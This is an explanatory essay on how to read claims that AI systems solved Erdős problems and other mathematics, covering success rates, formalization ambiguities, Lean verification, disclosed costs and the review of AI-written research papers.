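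Google DeepMind, Epoch AI and OpenAI have since disclosed how many problems their systems attempted. The share solved ranges from under 1% to about 9%. These figures aren't a sound basis for ranking the systems, because the teams chose problems and defined success differently.

### What "open" means on Bloom's list

Thomas Bloom started his list of Erdős's problems in early 2023 for his own use, because he found it hard to keep track of which ones people had solved. Erdős had scattered them over more than a thousand papers, and some were so unclear that Bloom had to work out the most sensible version. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, Bloom's website, erdosproblems.com, began with a couple of hundred problems and by the summer of 2026 listed 565 solved and 652 open ones.

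"Open" on Bloom's site means that he knows of no solution. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), explain that in practice this means at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution without finding one. That is much weaker evidence than decades of failed attempts at a proof. Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems on the site changed from open to solved, and some of those solutions were years old.

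In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. GPT-5 had in fact found papers that already contained the solutions, and the post has since disappeared. The searches were useful because a paper can settle an Erdős problem without mentioning Erdős. But they showed that GPT-5 was good at searching the literature, while the post implied it could do original research.

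Two hobbyists made a similar mistake that Christmas. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and Liam Price had been giving batches of Erdős problems to GPT-5.2, and Barreto posted what they believed was the first fully autonomous AI solution to an Erdős problem, #333. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. On 4 January 2026 the pair had a solution to #728, about when certain numbers divide others. A second AI tool, Aristotle, checked the logic, and nobody could find an earlier proof.

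Even the proof of #728, which GPT-5.2 produced, wasn't entirely new. Barreto has since stressed that the argument closely follows earlier human work, apparently by the number theorist Carl Pomerance. The pair also found that GPT-5.2 made little progress if they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they wrote prompts that made the problems seem easier than they were. Quanta Magazine doesn't report how many problems were in their batches, so #728 can't be used to calculate a success rate.

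AI solutions to Erdős problems often turn out to exist already, which rarely happens with human research, as Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*. They think this is because many of the solutions are so simple that nobody would have paid attention to them if a person had found them. For example, an offhand remark in a 1981 paper answers problem #1089, and its authors seem not to have noticed. Two separate AI efforts found a counterexample for #397 that turned out to be close to a question from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

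### Valid proofs of unintended statements

A formal proof establishes the statement in the file, but an Erdős problem written in ordinary language can often be formalized as several different statements. Problem #741 depends on the word "density", meaning the share of the whole numbers that a set contains. For the even numbers, this share approaches one half as more numbers are counted, but for some sets it never approaches a single value.

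Some sets of whole numbers have no exact density. One example is the numbers with an odd number of digits: 1 to 9, 100 to 999, 10,000 to 99,999 and so on. They make up 909 of the first 999 whole numbers, or 91%. There are still only 909 of them up to 9,999, or 9%, but by 99,999 their share is back at 91%. The upper density is the highest level the share keeps approaching, 10/11, and the lower density is the lowest, 1/11. The set has no exact density because these two values differ.

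An AI agent from Google DeepMind worked on two of these readings of the first part of #741. It disproved the version with exact density and proved the version with upper density, Adamczewski and Bloom explain, while the version with lower density remains open. Both proofs are valid, so someone had to decide which reading counted before Bloom's site could mark the problem as solved, as it now does.

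Sometimes the error is in Erdős's own wording. Problem #75 asks for an infinite graph, a network of points and connecting lines, that needs uncountably many colours if connected points must have different ones. Every finite part of the graph must also contain a large group of points with no connections between them. Erdős meant the graph to have ℵ₁ points, the smallest uncountable number, but left this condition out of a 1995 paper, and Bloom's site copied the wording accurately. Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia then answered a strengthened version by building a graph with more points than Erdős had intended.

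Experts outside the project discovered the mismatch. A 1982 paper that Erdős co-wrote also contained essentially the same answer, and one step was invalid until the researchers added the continuum hypothesis as an assumption. Lean would have caught the invalid step, but not the mismatch or the overlap with the 1982 paper.

### Aletheia's 700 attempts

Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia from 2 to 9 December 2025 on all 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open. Aletheia wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical language. The team chose not to rely on Lean because little of the research literature exists in Lean and many of the problem statements are flawed if taken literally. Another part of Aletheia screened the answers before people graded them.

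| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that Aletheia's own check passed as potentially correct | 212 |
| Answers that people could clearly mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the intended problem | 13 |
| Answers that seemed to be new | 5 |

Of the 200 gradable answers, 137 were fundamentally flawed, even though Aletheia had passed them. Another 50 were valid but answered a version of the problem that Erdős hadn't meant, often a trivial one. Of the 13 meaningful answers, five were existing solutions that Aletheia had located, and three were solutions it had worked out but that people later found in the literature.

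That left five apparently new results, three of which settled only one part of a problem with several parts. The team's experts thought that none of the five deserved its own research paper and that some were at the level of exercises for graduate students. People working with AI then extended the most interesting result, #1051, into a separate paper.

So many of the valid proofs answered the wrong question because a slip in a problem's statement can make it much easier to solve. Suppose that 70 of 700 listed problems contain such a slip, and that an AI system solves 70% of those but only 1% of the other 630. It would produce 49 proofs of faulty statements and about six of sound ones, so nearly nine in ten of its proofs would answer the wrong question, even without any attempt to cheat. Of Aletheia's 63 valid proofs, 50 (79%) did so.

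Dividing the table's counts by 700 gives a success rate of 9% for technically correct answers, 1.9% for meaningful ones and 0.7% for new ones. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, warns against treating 13 out of 700 as a rate of successful proofs. The 13 include solutions that Aletheia only looked up, and nobody has confirmed that all 700 problems were open.

Even the count of five new solutions was provisional. The team had counted as many as nine before it finished searching the literature, and it called its final classification an upper bound on novelty. Quanta Magazine later reported four new solutions and nine old ones. The table could also miss successes, because people graded only the answers that passed Aletheia's own check and would not have seen a correct proof among the other 488.

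Feng and colleagues published these figures on Terence Tao's advice. They also reported that the longest and hardest step was finding out whether a correct solution was already in the literature and whether it addressed the intended problem. A count of successes leaves out that work and the time people spent on the 137 flawed answers.

### Nine results from 353 formal statements

A different Google DeepMind team, Tsoukalas and colleagues, announced in May 2026 that its best agent had resolved "9 of 353 open Erdős problems" for a few hundred dollars per problem. The agent searched for proofs in Lean and worked on every Erdős statement then in Formal Conjectures, an open-source library Google DeepMind maintains of unsolved problems written in Lean.

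The 353 were formal statements, though, and one problem can have several. Some statements were separate parts of one problem, and others were variants from the commentary around it. Adamczewski and Bloom traced the nine results to seven problems:

| Problems | What the agent settled |
|---|---|
| #26, #125, #152, #846 | The problem, without ambiguity |
| #741 | Two of three readings of "density" |
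| #12 | Two of three parts |
| #138 | Only a variant, which Erdős had also posed |

The last two remain open. With #26, the looseness helped because the agent disproved a weaker claim than the original. The original must then also be false, so the agent proved more than the problem required.

Nine out of 353 is 2.5%, but changing the nine to four would not be a fair correction, because the four are problems and the 353 are statements. The comparison with Aletheia's 0.7% is also unfair, because the 353 were statements that people had already written in Lean. That selection favours problems that are easy to state formally and was not based on mathematical interest.

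The cost per solution should also include the failed attempts. If the agent had spent $300 on each of the 353 statements, the total would have been about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 for each of the nine results. "A few hundred dollars per problem" is the cost of a single attempt, or of a single successful one, and someone planning to buy solutions would need the larger figure.

### FrontierMath Erdős

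Bloom had criticised the use of his own list as a benchmark. The problems vary hugely in difficulty and importance, and many of those that AI had solved were obscure ones that needed only small changes to well-known methods. FrontierMath Erdős, the benchmark he built with Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI, is meant to correct this by using good problems chosen before any model attempts them.

From the 652 open problems, Bloom selected 65 that seemed the hardest and most interesting. Each had to be a problem whose solution by a person would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. The 65 problems became 68 conjectures because one has two parts and another was split into three. The latter asks how many colours are needed to paint the plane so that no two points at distance 1 have the same colour. Mathematicians know the answer is five, six or seven, so each of these became a separate conjecture.

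Fifty of the Lean statements came from Formal Conjectures. Software drafted the other 18, and Bloom reviewed each for accuracy. Where a problem had several readings, he picked the one closest to its spirit, which was usually the hardest. AI systems therefore couldn't choose the easiest reading unless Bloom had missed the ambiguity.

Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It could use Lean, other mathematical software and an offline collection of 476,000 papers dated up to 2022, but it had no internet access or human help. A proof or disproof counted if Comparator, the Lean tool for checking untrusted proofs, accepted it.

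A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68, or 3%. The other four models, OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, resolved none. Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets or a different set-up, and its total rose to five.

| Conjecture | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
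| #1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| #74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| #126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| #548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| #571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem #1, which Erdős posed in 1931, was probably the oldest problem still open on Bloom's list. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two selections have the same total. Both {1, 2, 4, 8} and {3, 5, 6, 7} have this property, but the largest number in the second set is 7 rather than 8. Erdős conjectured that in any such set of *n* numbers, the largest must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^*n*. Astra disproved this by showing that for any fraction, however small, some set's largest number is below that fraction of 2^*n*.

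Astra first disproved #1 during the official run, but the benchmark score doesn't include it. OpenAI hadn't yet published prices for the model, so the software used the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, which were roughly half of Astra's actual prices. The disproof cost $405 at the actual prices, which was over the limit. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore left one of the most famous results out of the score, which a developer writing an announcement would have had little reason to do.

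(The correction isn't perfect. Astra's budget display showed about $140 remaining when it had already spent $300 at the real prices, and it might have paced itself differently with accurate information.)

Repeated attempts show that, for the problems and budgets tested, Astra could solve a few problems reliably and most not at all, so its 3% score is a poor guide to its chance of solving any given problem. It solved #74 and #126 in all ten attempts and three others in four out of ten, but failed in all 172 completed attempts on 56 of the remaining conjectures. Almost no entry in the other registries includes such evidence of repeatability.

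In the same experiment, the cost per solution depends on which attempts are counted. The cheapest success cost $47. The official run cost roughly $20,000 and produced two solutions, or about $10,000 each including failures. All the attempts cost over $220,000 and solved five conjectures, or about $44,000 each. The last figure is high partly because Adamczewski and Bloom kept paying for repeats of problems that Astra had already solved, which a buyer wouldn't do.

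Fixing the list in advance addresses Tao's complaint about unreported failures, and Lean still checks each proof, so Epoch can't favor a model when grading. The choice of problems is less neutral, and Bloom calls it very personal. Seven of the 68 problems concern Sidon sets, in which no two pairs of numbers have the same sum. One good idea about these sets might conceivably solve all seven and add about ten percentage points to a model's score.

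The scores may also understate what the models can do in mathematics. A model might find a correct argument but use up its budget while translating it into Lean, especially if it must also prove standard theorems that Lean's library lacks. The benchmark also gives no credit for proving that one of the conjectures implies a famous unsolved one, a result mathematicians would value because it shows why the conjecture is so hard.

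Some of the remaining problems were within reach of AI. By 29 October, 17 of the 68 conjectures (25%) had a solution, according to Epoch AI's page for the benchmark, which lists solutions from any source. That figure combines Epoch's own runs with work by others who used unknown budgets, so it isn't any model's score. Many of the solutions came from a single release by OpenAI.

### OpenAI's 4,000 problems

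In August 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems in mathematics and computer science and put the cost of each at under $2,000. The programmer Simon Willison, who otherwise described the release with some admiration, wrote on his blog that there was no information on how many problems had cost $2,000 without being solved (Willison 2026).

OpenAI gave a partial answer with a much larger release on 6 October. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) summarises it as 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, from about 4,000 attempted problems. An unreleased internal model produced the manuscripts, which list OpenAI as the author and name no people. The results include the first proof that a whole strip of the region relevant to the Riemann hypothesis contains no zeros of the zeta function.

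The success rate is about 9% if each family counts as one solved problem. But *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions for only 63% of the 372 and solutions of special cases for another 27%. Four days after the release, when the article appeared, 42% had a complete Lean proof.

| Definition of success | Approximate number | Share of 4,000 |
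|---|---|---|
| Any released result | 372 | 9% |
| Full solution, by OpenAI's account | 234 | 6% |
| Complete Lean proof by 10 October | 156 | 4% |

The bottom row will rise as OpenAI adds the Lean proofs it has promised, so 4% is the share of results Lean had confirmed, not an estimate of the share that are right. OpenAI had also withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 by then. Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal for research at this level.

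They also noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Aletheia's 50 misdirected proofs are a good reason to check, although the risk varies a lot between results. The formal statement about the zeta function is nine lines long and uses the definition from Lean's library, so there is little room for a mistake. A statement that needs several new definitions would deserve more suspicion.

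The figure of 4,000 improves on the August release, but a list would be more informative than a total. To interpret the 9%, an outsider would need to know which problems the model failed on, who chose them and how many tries each one got. Leech and colleagues mention that OpenAI earlier announced a success rate of 45%. The model is unlikely to have become five times worse, so the difference probably reflects which problems OpenAI chose and what it counted.

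The disclosed cost also leaves out failed attempts. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate at $100 to $1,000. There were nearly 11 attempted problems for every family of results, so if a failure cost as much as a success, the price per family would be about $1,100 to $11,000. It could well be higher. In Epoch's official run, Astra's failures cost more than its successes because a failed attempt continued until the money ran out.

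The zeta function result didn't come from OpenAI's standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far longer than the three-hour average. For almost all the other results, OpenAI says that one AI agent worked from one prompt, according to a Scientific American report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). If so, people gave very little help during the search. However, outsiders can examine the prompts for only ten of the results, for which OpenAI also published summaries of the model's reasoning.

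Bloom's 68 conjectures partly test whether OpenAI picked easy targets. He had chosen them in August for their difficulty and interest, and Astra had failed on 63 of them even with extra attempts. A release made up mostly of forgotten or trivial problems would not have included solutions to many conjectures on that list.

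## Expert reading and Lean checks of major AI proofs

The unit distance problem, number 90 on Bloom's list, was far better known than the Erdős problems that AI had solved earlier. An internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about it, and OpenAI announced the result on 20 May 2026. By then nine mathematicians had read the proof and written a simpler one. A complete Lean version followed on 26 June.

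The mathematicians explained why the argument works, how new it is and why people had missed it. The Lean check made it nearly certain that the argument is correct. Other major AI proofs of 2026 had a different mix of checks. The most famous, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, has a Lean version but no version that a person could read. No check of a finished proof can show how many attempts it took or how much people steered the model.

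### The conjecture and the counterexample

Erdős studied how many pairs of points can be exactly 1 apart among *n* points on a flat surface. Points spaced 1 apart in a row give *n* − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. In 1946 he did slightly better by rescaling the grid so that length 1 matched a distance that occurs in many directions. This gives *n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*) pairs for some constant *C*. The extra part of the exponent shrinks towards 0 as *n* grows, and Erdős conjectured that this happens in every arrangement.

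OpenAI (2026) reports that, for some fixed δ > 0 and infinitely many *n*, the model's construction gives an arrangement with at least *n*^(1+δ) pairs.

Alon, Bloom and colleagues explain the model's construction in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*. The points of Erdős's grid are the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form *a* + *bi* where *a* and *b* are whole numbers. The model replaced them with a series of larger number systems. Each number in these systems corresponds to a point with *f* complex coordinates, and *f* grows along the series. Each system has a large set of steps with length 1 in every coordinate. Keeping only one coordinate of each point gives points in the plane, and those steps still have length 1.

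Each arrangement has at most *A*^*f* points and at least half of *B*^*f* unit distances, where *A* and *B* stay the same along the series. If *B* is larger than *A*, it follows that:

*unit distances ≥ ½ × n^(log B ÷ log A)*

If *A* were 100 and *B* were 110, for example, the exponent would be about 1.02. It is hard to find number systems that keep *B* above *A* however large *f* becomes. A theorem that Golod and Shafarevich proved in the 1960s supplies them.

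### What the nine readers added

OpenAI chose the readers. Daniel Litt, for example, writes that two OpenAI researchers asked him to check the proof because he knew the relevant number theory. The readers were therefore less independent than a journal's referees, but they published a full proof under their own names, which is much stronger evidence than an endorsement.

They also improved the argument. The model had used many primes, and Will Sawin noticed that one was enough. The simplified proof gives an explicit exponent, though it exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10^−38. Sawin's *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026) raised the exponent to 1.014114, according to Senger's *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (2026). The best upper bound is still 4/3, so the true exponent remains unknown. Others tried to raise Sawin's exponent in the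 following weeks, and *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) cites an online discussion and two sets of computed certificates from that time.

The readers could also judge how hard the problem was. Bloom thinks a person would have needed to spend serious time on it, try to disprove something Erdős believed, see promise in generalising the old grid, and know enough class field theory, an advanced part of number theory. Few people would have done all this. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, without hesitation. But he was relieved that it contained a counterexample rather than a proof of the conjecture, because he thought a proof would have required a major new idea.

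Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest series of hints that would let an expert rebuild it. He guesses this one needs few, starting with "look for a counterexample" and "take the best known construction and generalize it". Melanie Matchett Wood believes the assembled experts would have found the counterexample in about the time they spent reading it, if anyone had given them a reason to look. Jacob Tsimerman, who had tried and failed to find a counterexample, warns that it is always tempting to call a finished proof obvious.

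Wood also said that the paper's novelty was hard to judge because the model left out closely related earlier work. Readers would assume that a human author didn't know that work, but the model was in some sense familiar with all of it.

### From a conditional proof to a complete one

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who helps maintain Lean's library mathlib, wanted a formal version of the disproof. In the Xena Project's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, he explains that he had stopped trusting many human mathematicians on technical details. He knew many of the people vouching for the disproof and trusted "a few" of them.

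The first formal versions assumed the hardest number theory without proving it. Rute (2025) had warned other Lean users that every added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust. *Beyond the Library* (2026), which presents an AI system for translating research papers into Lean, compares its own version with the one by Logical Intelligence's Aleph Prover.

| Lean version | Lines of code | Assumptions beyond Lean's standard axioms |
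|---|---|---|
| Aleph Prover, May | About 33,000 | Two older theorems |
| *Beyond the Library*, June | 14,831 | The same two theorems |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, directed by Boris Alexeev of OpenAI, 26 June | 1.2 million | None |

The two assumptions were the Golod–Shafarevich theorem and a related estimate by Shafarevich. Mathematicians had accepted both for decades, so removing these assumptions added little confidence in the counterexample, but it did show what the model could do. Buzzard says the missing theory takes more than 100 pages to prove. He had helped run a summer school on formalising class field theory in 2025. A year later, people had nearly finished formalising the easier "local" half, but the "global" half, which this proof needs, had seemed like a fantasy.

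Sol wrote its 1.2 million lines in three weeks, while people took nine years to write Mathlib's 2.3 million. Buzzard found some of Sol's code horrible, but when he ran it on his own machine it did prove hard theorems of global class field theory. He concluded that large AI-generated bodies of formal mathematics were inevitable.

Alexeev used his employer's model to check his employer's result. This conflict of interest hardly matters for correctness, because anyone can download the *Erdos90* files from plby and rerun them. It matters more for judging how much he had to steer Sol, which can't be determined from the files.

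### Which statement Lean checked

Morrison gives the formal statement in *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false* that there is a δ > 0 such that, for every *N*, some set of *n* ≥ *N* points in the plane has at least *n*^(1+δ) unordered pairs at distance exactly 1.

Morrison adds that the file uses ordinary Euclidean distance. This matters because Lean's default distance between plain pairs of real numbers is the larger of the horizontal and vertical gaps. Under that definition, one could put half the points on a short vertical line and the other half on a matching line one unit to the right. Every point on one line would then be at distance 1 from every point on the other, which gives *n*²/4 pairs. Lean would accept this easy proof, but it would be irrelevant to Erdős's problem.

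A second Lean proof, by contrast, has a correct but weaker statement. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, wrote a one-page disproof that uses more elementary tools. Reservoir's *erdos-unit-distance-comparator* states its result that for every constant *C*, there are arbitrarily large sets of *n* points with more than *n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*) unit distances. This refutes the precise bound that Erdős proposed in 1946. It doesn't refute the looser conjecture that the exponent approaches 1 as *n* grows, because the exponent could do so more slowly than Erdős expected. A reader who saw only "unit distance conjecture false, checked in Lean" could easily confuse the two.

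### A counterexample anyone can check

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps whose outputs are polynomials in their inputs. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches volume near each point. The conjecture was that if this number is the same everywhere and isn't zero, another polynomial map can undo the first one. On 20 July 2026 Alpöge posted a map from three numbers to three numbers that disproves it, as Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports:

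*first output = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)*

*second output = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)*

*third output = 2x − 3x²y − x³z*

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all map to (−1/4, 0, 0), so the map has no inverse. A patient reader can check this by hand.

The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture hardly needed a proof assistant, but people checked it with two. A Lean check appeared on the day of the announcement, and Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) later verified the map in Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They report that Alpöge credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with "work leading to the map", which doesn't specify how much of the search Claude did alone.

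### The matrix multiplication exponent

The exponent of matrix multiplication describes how the work of multiplying two *n*-by-*n* grids of numbers grows with *n*. The schoolbook method has an exponent of 3, so doubling *n* multiplies the work by eight. In October 2026 OpenAI published a method with an exponent of 9/4, which reduces that factor to about 4.8. On 24 November it published *The matrix multiplication exponent is nine fourths*, which proves that no method can have a lower exponent.

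People outside OpenAI re-proved the October half. *OpenAI Claims It Has Proved the Exact Limit of Matrix Multiplication* (Faisal, 2026) reports an independent proof by Rafael Pass, and *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) gives an explicit algorithm.

The November half is harder to confirm by example, because it covers every possible method. *AI生成手稿宣称破解矩阵乘法指数极限，OpenAI称结论仍待复核* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives a lower bound of *n*^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, not counting multiplications by fixed constants. For *n* = 1,000 that is about 2.8 million, compared with a billion for the schoolbook method.

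The Lean version states that the exponent is exactly 9/4 over every field, meaning every number system that allows addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) describes an outside rebuild of the code that passed both Lean's own checker and nanoda. OpenAI's paper also has a result on how much computation it takes to detect repeated items in a list. OpenAI's Lean code proves this result only for a restricted kind of network, and the auditors supplied the formal link to ordinary logic circuits.

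### Seventeen million lines on the Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that the zeros of the zeta function, apart from those at the negative even numbers, all have real part 1/2. If true, this limits how far the number of primes up to any point can stray from the standard estimate. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the conjecture.

The mathematician published about 17 million lines of Lean without an ordinary paper. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians announced the next day that several proof checkers had accepted every step. Using more than one checker was a sensible precaution after the summer's kernel errors, particularly because nobody could check the argument by reading it.

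Running the checkers did not establish whether the formal statement correctly expressed the Riemann hypothesis. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, pointed out on the day of the announcement that experts still had to check this. Mathlib had contained a short definition of the hypothesis for years, so the experts had an agreed text to compare the statement with. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed the files as a proof of the classical conjecture. The files also prove a generalisation to a family of related functions.

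### What still rests on the developer's word

Headlines about the Riemann proof disagreed about who had found it. Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem* (2026) credits AI, while Williams's title credits "an Anthropic mathematician". Alpöge himself says he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late on. The Lean files don't show which of them did most of the work.

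There had also been at least one earlier attempt. Anthropic reported in August that Claude had failed to resolve the Riemann hypothesis but had produced a partial result about the zeros. Outsiders might never have heard of the failure without that partial result.

For the unit distance problem, OpenAI says that a general-purpose model found the proof without human guidance while the company was testing it on a collection of Erdős problems. The announcement doesn't give the size of the collection. Alon and colleagues repeat that the model produced the mathematics "in one shot" and that people then refined the writing, but Alon and colleagues didn't witness the process themselves. Wood objected that one success doesn't show how often AI systems have proposed false proofs. OpenAI later measured how often its models solved this problem with different amounts of computing. That helps with repeatability,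 though only on a problem chosen because a model had already solved it.

Cost is equally hard to verify, because checking the proofs doesn't show how much they cost to produce. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, took OpenAI's August figure to mean under $2,000 for each of its ten results. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* cites press reports of about $2,000 for all ten, a roughly tenfold difference.

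Lean can't resolve disputes over credit either. In September OpenAI announced a Lean-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can produce infinite speeds. Scientific American reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accused the company of tackling the problem after learning of a method he and Alpöge were using on a related problem. OpenAI denies this, and the theorem is true regardless of who is right.

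### Proofs that nobody understands

Alpöge tried to produce a readable version of the Riemann proof. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that it grew to more than 250,000 pages and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". At 50 pages a day, reading it would take almost 14 years.

Many mathematicians see this as a serious loss. A writer for the newsletter Understanding AI compares proving theorems to doing homework, where the understanding matters more than the answer. Even the readable unit distance proof disappointed some people. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that several of the experts would have learned far more from a proof that Erdős was right. Bloom gave "a moderated yes" when considering whether the counterexample had taught mathematicians anything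 about the problem. It revealed an unexpected use of number theory but introduced no powerful new geometric tools.

One reply is that truth is useful without understanding. Mathematicians have proved many theorems by assuming the Riemann hypothesis, and those theorems no longer need the assumption. Another is that understanding can come later. Alon and colleagues shortened the model's unit distance argument to a few pages, and Shpilka did something similar for matrix multiplication. People who simplify a checked proof at least know that it is correct.

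The second reply is convincing for proofs of ordinary length, but it is more of a hope for a 250,000-page proof, which may have a short explanation that nobody has found. Understanding a proof also matters for judging the AI. Gowers and his colleagues had to follow the unit distance proof before he could estimate how many hints it needed. Outsiders know that the result of the Riemann proof is extremely hard to reach, but they can't yet say whether the proof took a few new ideas or an enormous amount of routine work.

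The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Buzzard judged Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to reveal a lot about AI but add nothing to mathematics. He was already 99.9% sure that Andrew Wiles's original proof was right.

### Cheap checking and scarce readers

Wiles's proof was 129 pages long and took months to verify. In July 2026, Alpöge's friend Mathew sent Buzzard a 12-page AI-generated counterexample to a 60-year-old question posed by Alexander Grothendieck. Buzzard refused to read it and asked for a Lean version, which Claude Fable produced within four hours. He then needed less than five minutes to confirm that the 1,076 lines compiled and that the statement used only standard definitions from mathlib.

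That is close to the best case. A statement with several new definitions takes longer, and the reader has to know the field. The public benchmark run by Lean therefore uses Comparator to verify solutions automatically, but new problems are carefully reviewed before anyone can attempt them.

Victor Wang, another of the nine readers of the unit distance result, thought checking had gone smoothly because the final argument took only a few pages, and that people might have been less willing to give a longer one the time. By late November OpenAI's repository held 730 manuscripts in 375 families. If each manuscript took an expert 40 hours, reading them all would take about 29,000 hours, or roughly 16 years of full-time work. Reading one formal statement per family at half an hour each would take less than 190 hours.

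However, only about 42% of the main results had a formal version. The share was the same in early October, so either OpenAI hasn't updated the figure or the promised Lean proofs are arriving no faster than new manuscripts. AI agents also review some of the formal statements. According to noze, the files for OpenAI's ten August results give their review status as "agent-reviewed", although a person would have had to read only twelve formal statements instead of 249 pages. An AI reviewer may catch a wrong definition of distance, but it may miss the mistake if it has the same weaknesses as the system that wrote the statement.

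## AI-written papers in peer review

Most research can't go through a proof checker, so the usual outside check on AI-written papers about experiments is peer review. In 2025 a paper by the AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, received review scores high enough for a workshop at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference.

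That result is weak evidence that AI can do good research. People had picked the paper from a larger batch, the workshop accepted about 70% of submissions, and the developers checked the code and found a problem that reviewers could not easily see. Two tests in 2026 were more informative because experts judged every result. AI systems did well on mathematical problems whose solutions were known but unpublished, and failed at open-ended machine learning research.

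### What reviewers can see

Reviewers rarely rerun a paper's experiments. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) notes that NeurIPS, another leading machine learning conference, tells reviewers to examine a paper's core arguments but doesn't expect them to verify every line. A careful reader can notice that a conclusion doesn't follow from a table, but it is much harder to tell that the numbers came from a bug or that nobody ran the experiment.

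AI systems do produce papers with such errors. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites an evaluation by Beel and colleagues in which five of twelve automated experiments failed, and four of seven finished manuscripts contained wrong or invented numbers. It also cites a study by Luo and colleagues of hidden flaws in the methods of AI research systems. Audits based on the manuscript alone were right 53.7% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing on that set of papers. Audits that also used the working files from the research were right 81.5% of the time.

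### The AI Scientist's workshop paper

The AI Scientist uses existing language models to carry out a whole research project, including proposing an idea, searching the literature, writing and running code, plotting the results and writing the paper. To test it, Sakana AI and its university partners arranged with ICLR's leaders and the organisers of a 2025 workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", to submit AI-written papers for review. The workshop welcomes negative results. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions were AI-written, but not which ones, and could opt out of reviewing them. The team agreed in advance to withdraw any AI-written paper that passed review, because researchers had not yet settled whether conferences should publish such work.

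The team submitted three papers. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), the technical report on the system, explains how people chose them:

1. The system produced about twenty ideas from the workshop's theme, and about twenty more after the team changed the instructions to favour practical applications.
2. People picked three of these roughly forty ideas.
3. The system carried out each idea several times, and each run produced a complete manuscript.
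4. People read the manuscripts and submitted the best one for each idea.

Nobody edited the text, code or figures of the chosen papers. The report compares the selection to a professor deciding which students' work is ready to submit. The comparison fairly describes normal practice, but the selection means that the three submissions were the best of a larger number. If the system had made five attempts at each idea, for example, the reviewers would have seen three manuscripts out of fifteen. The team was open about this, writing that it wanted to find out whether the system could produce at least one paper that passed, "not what fraction of the time it can do so".

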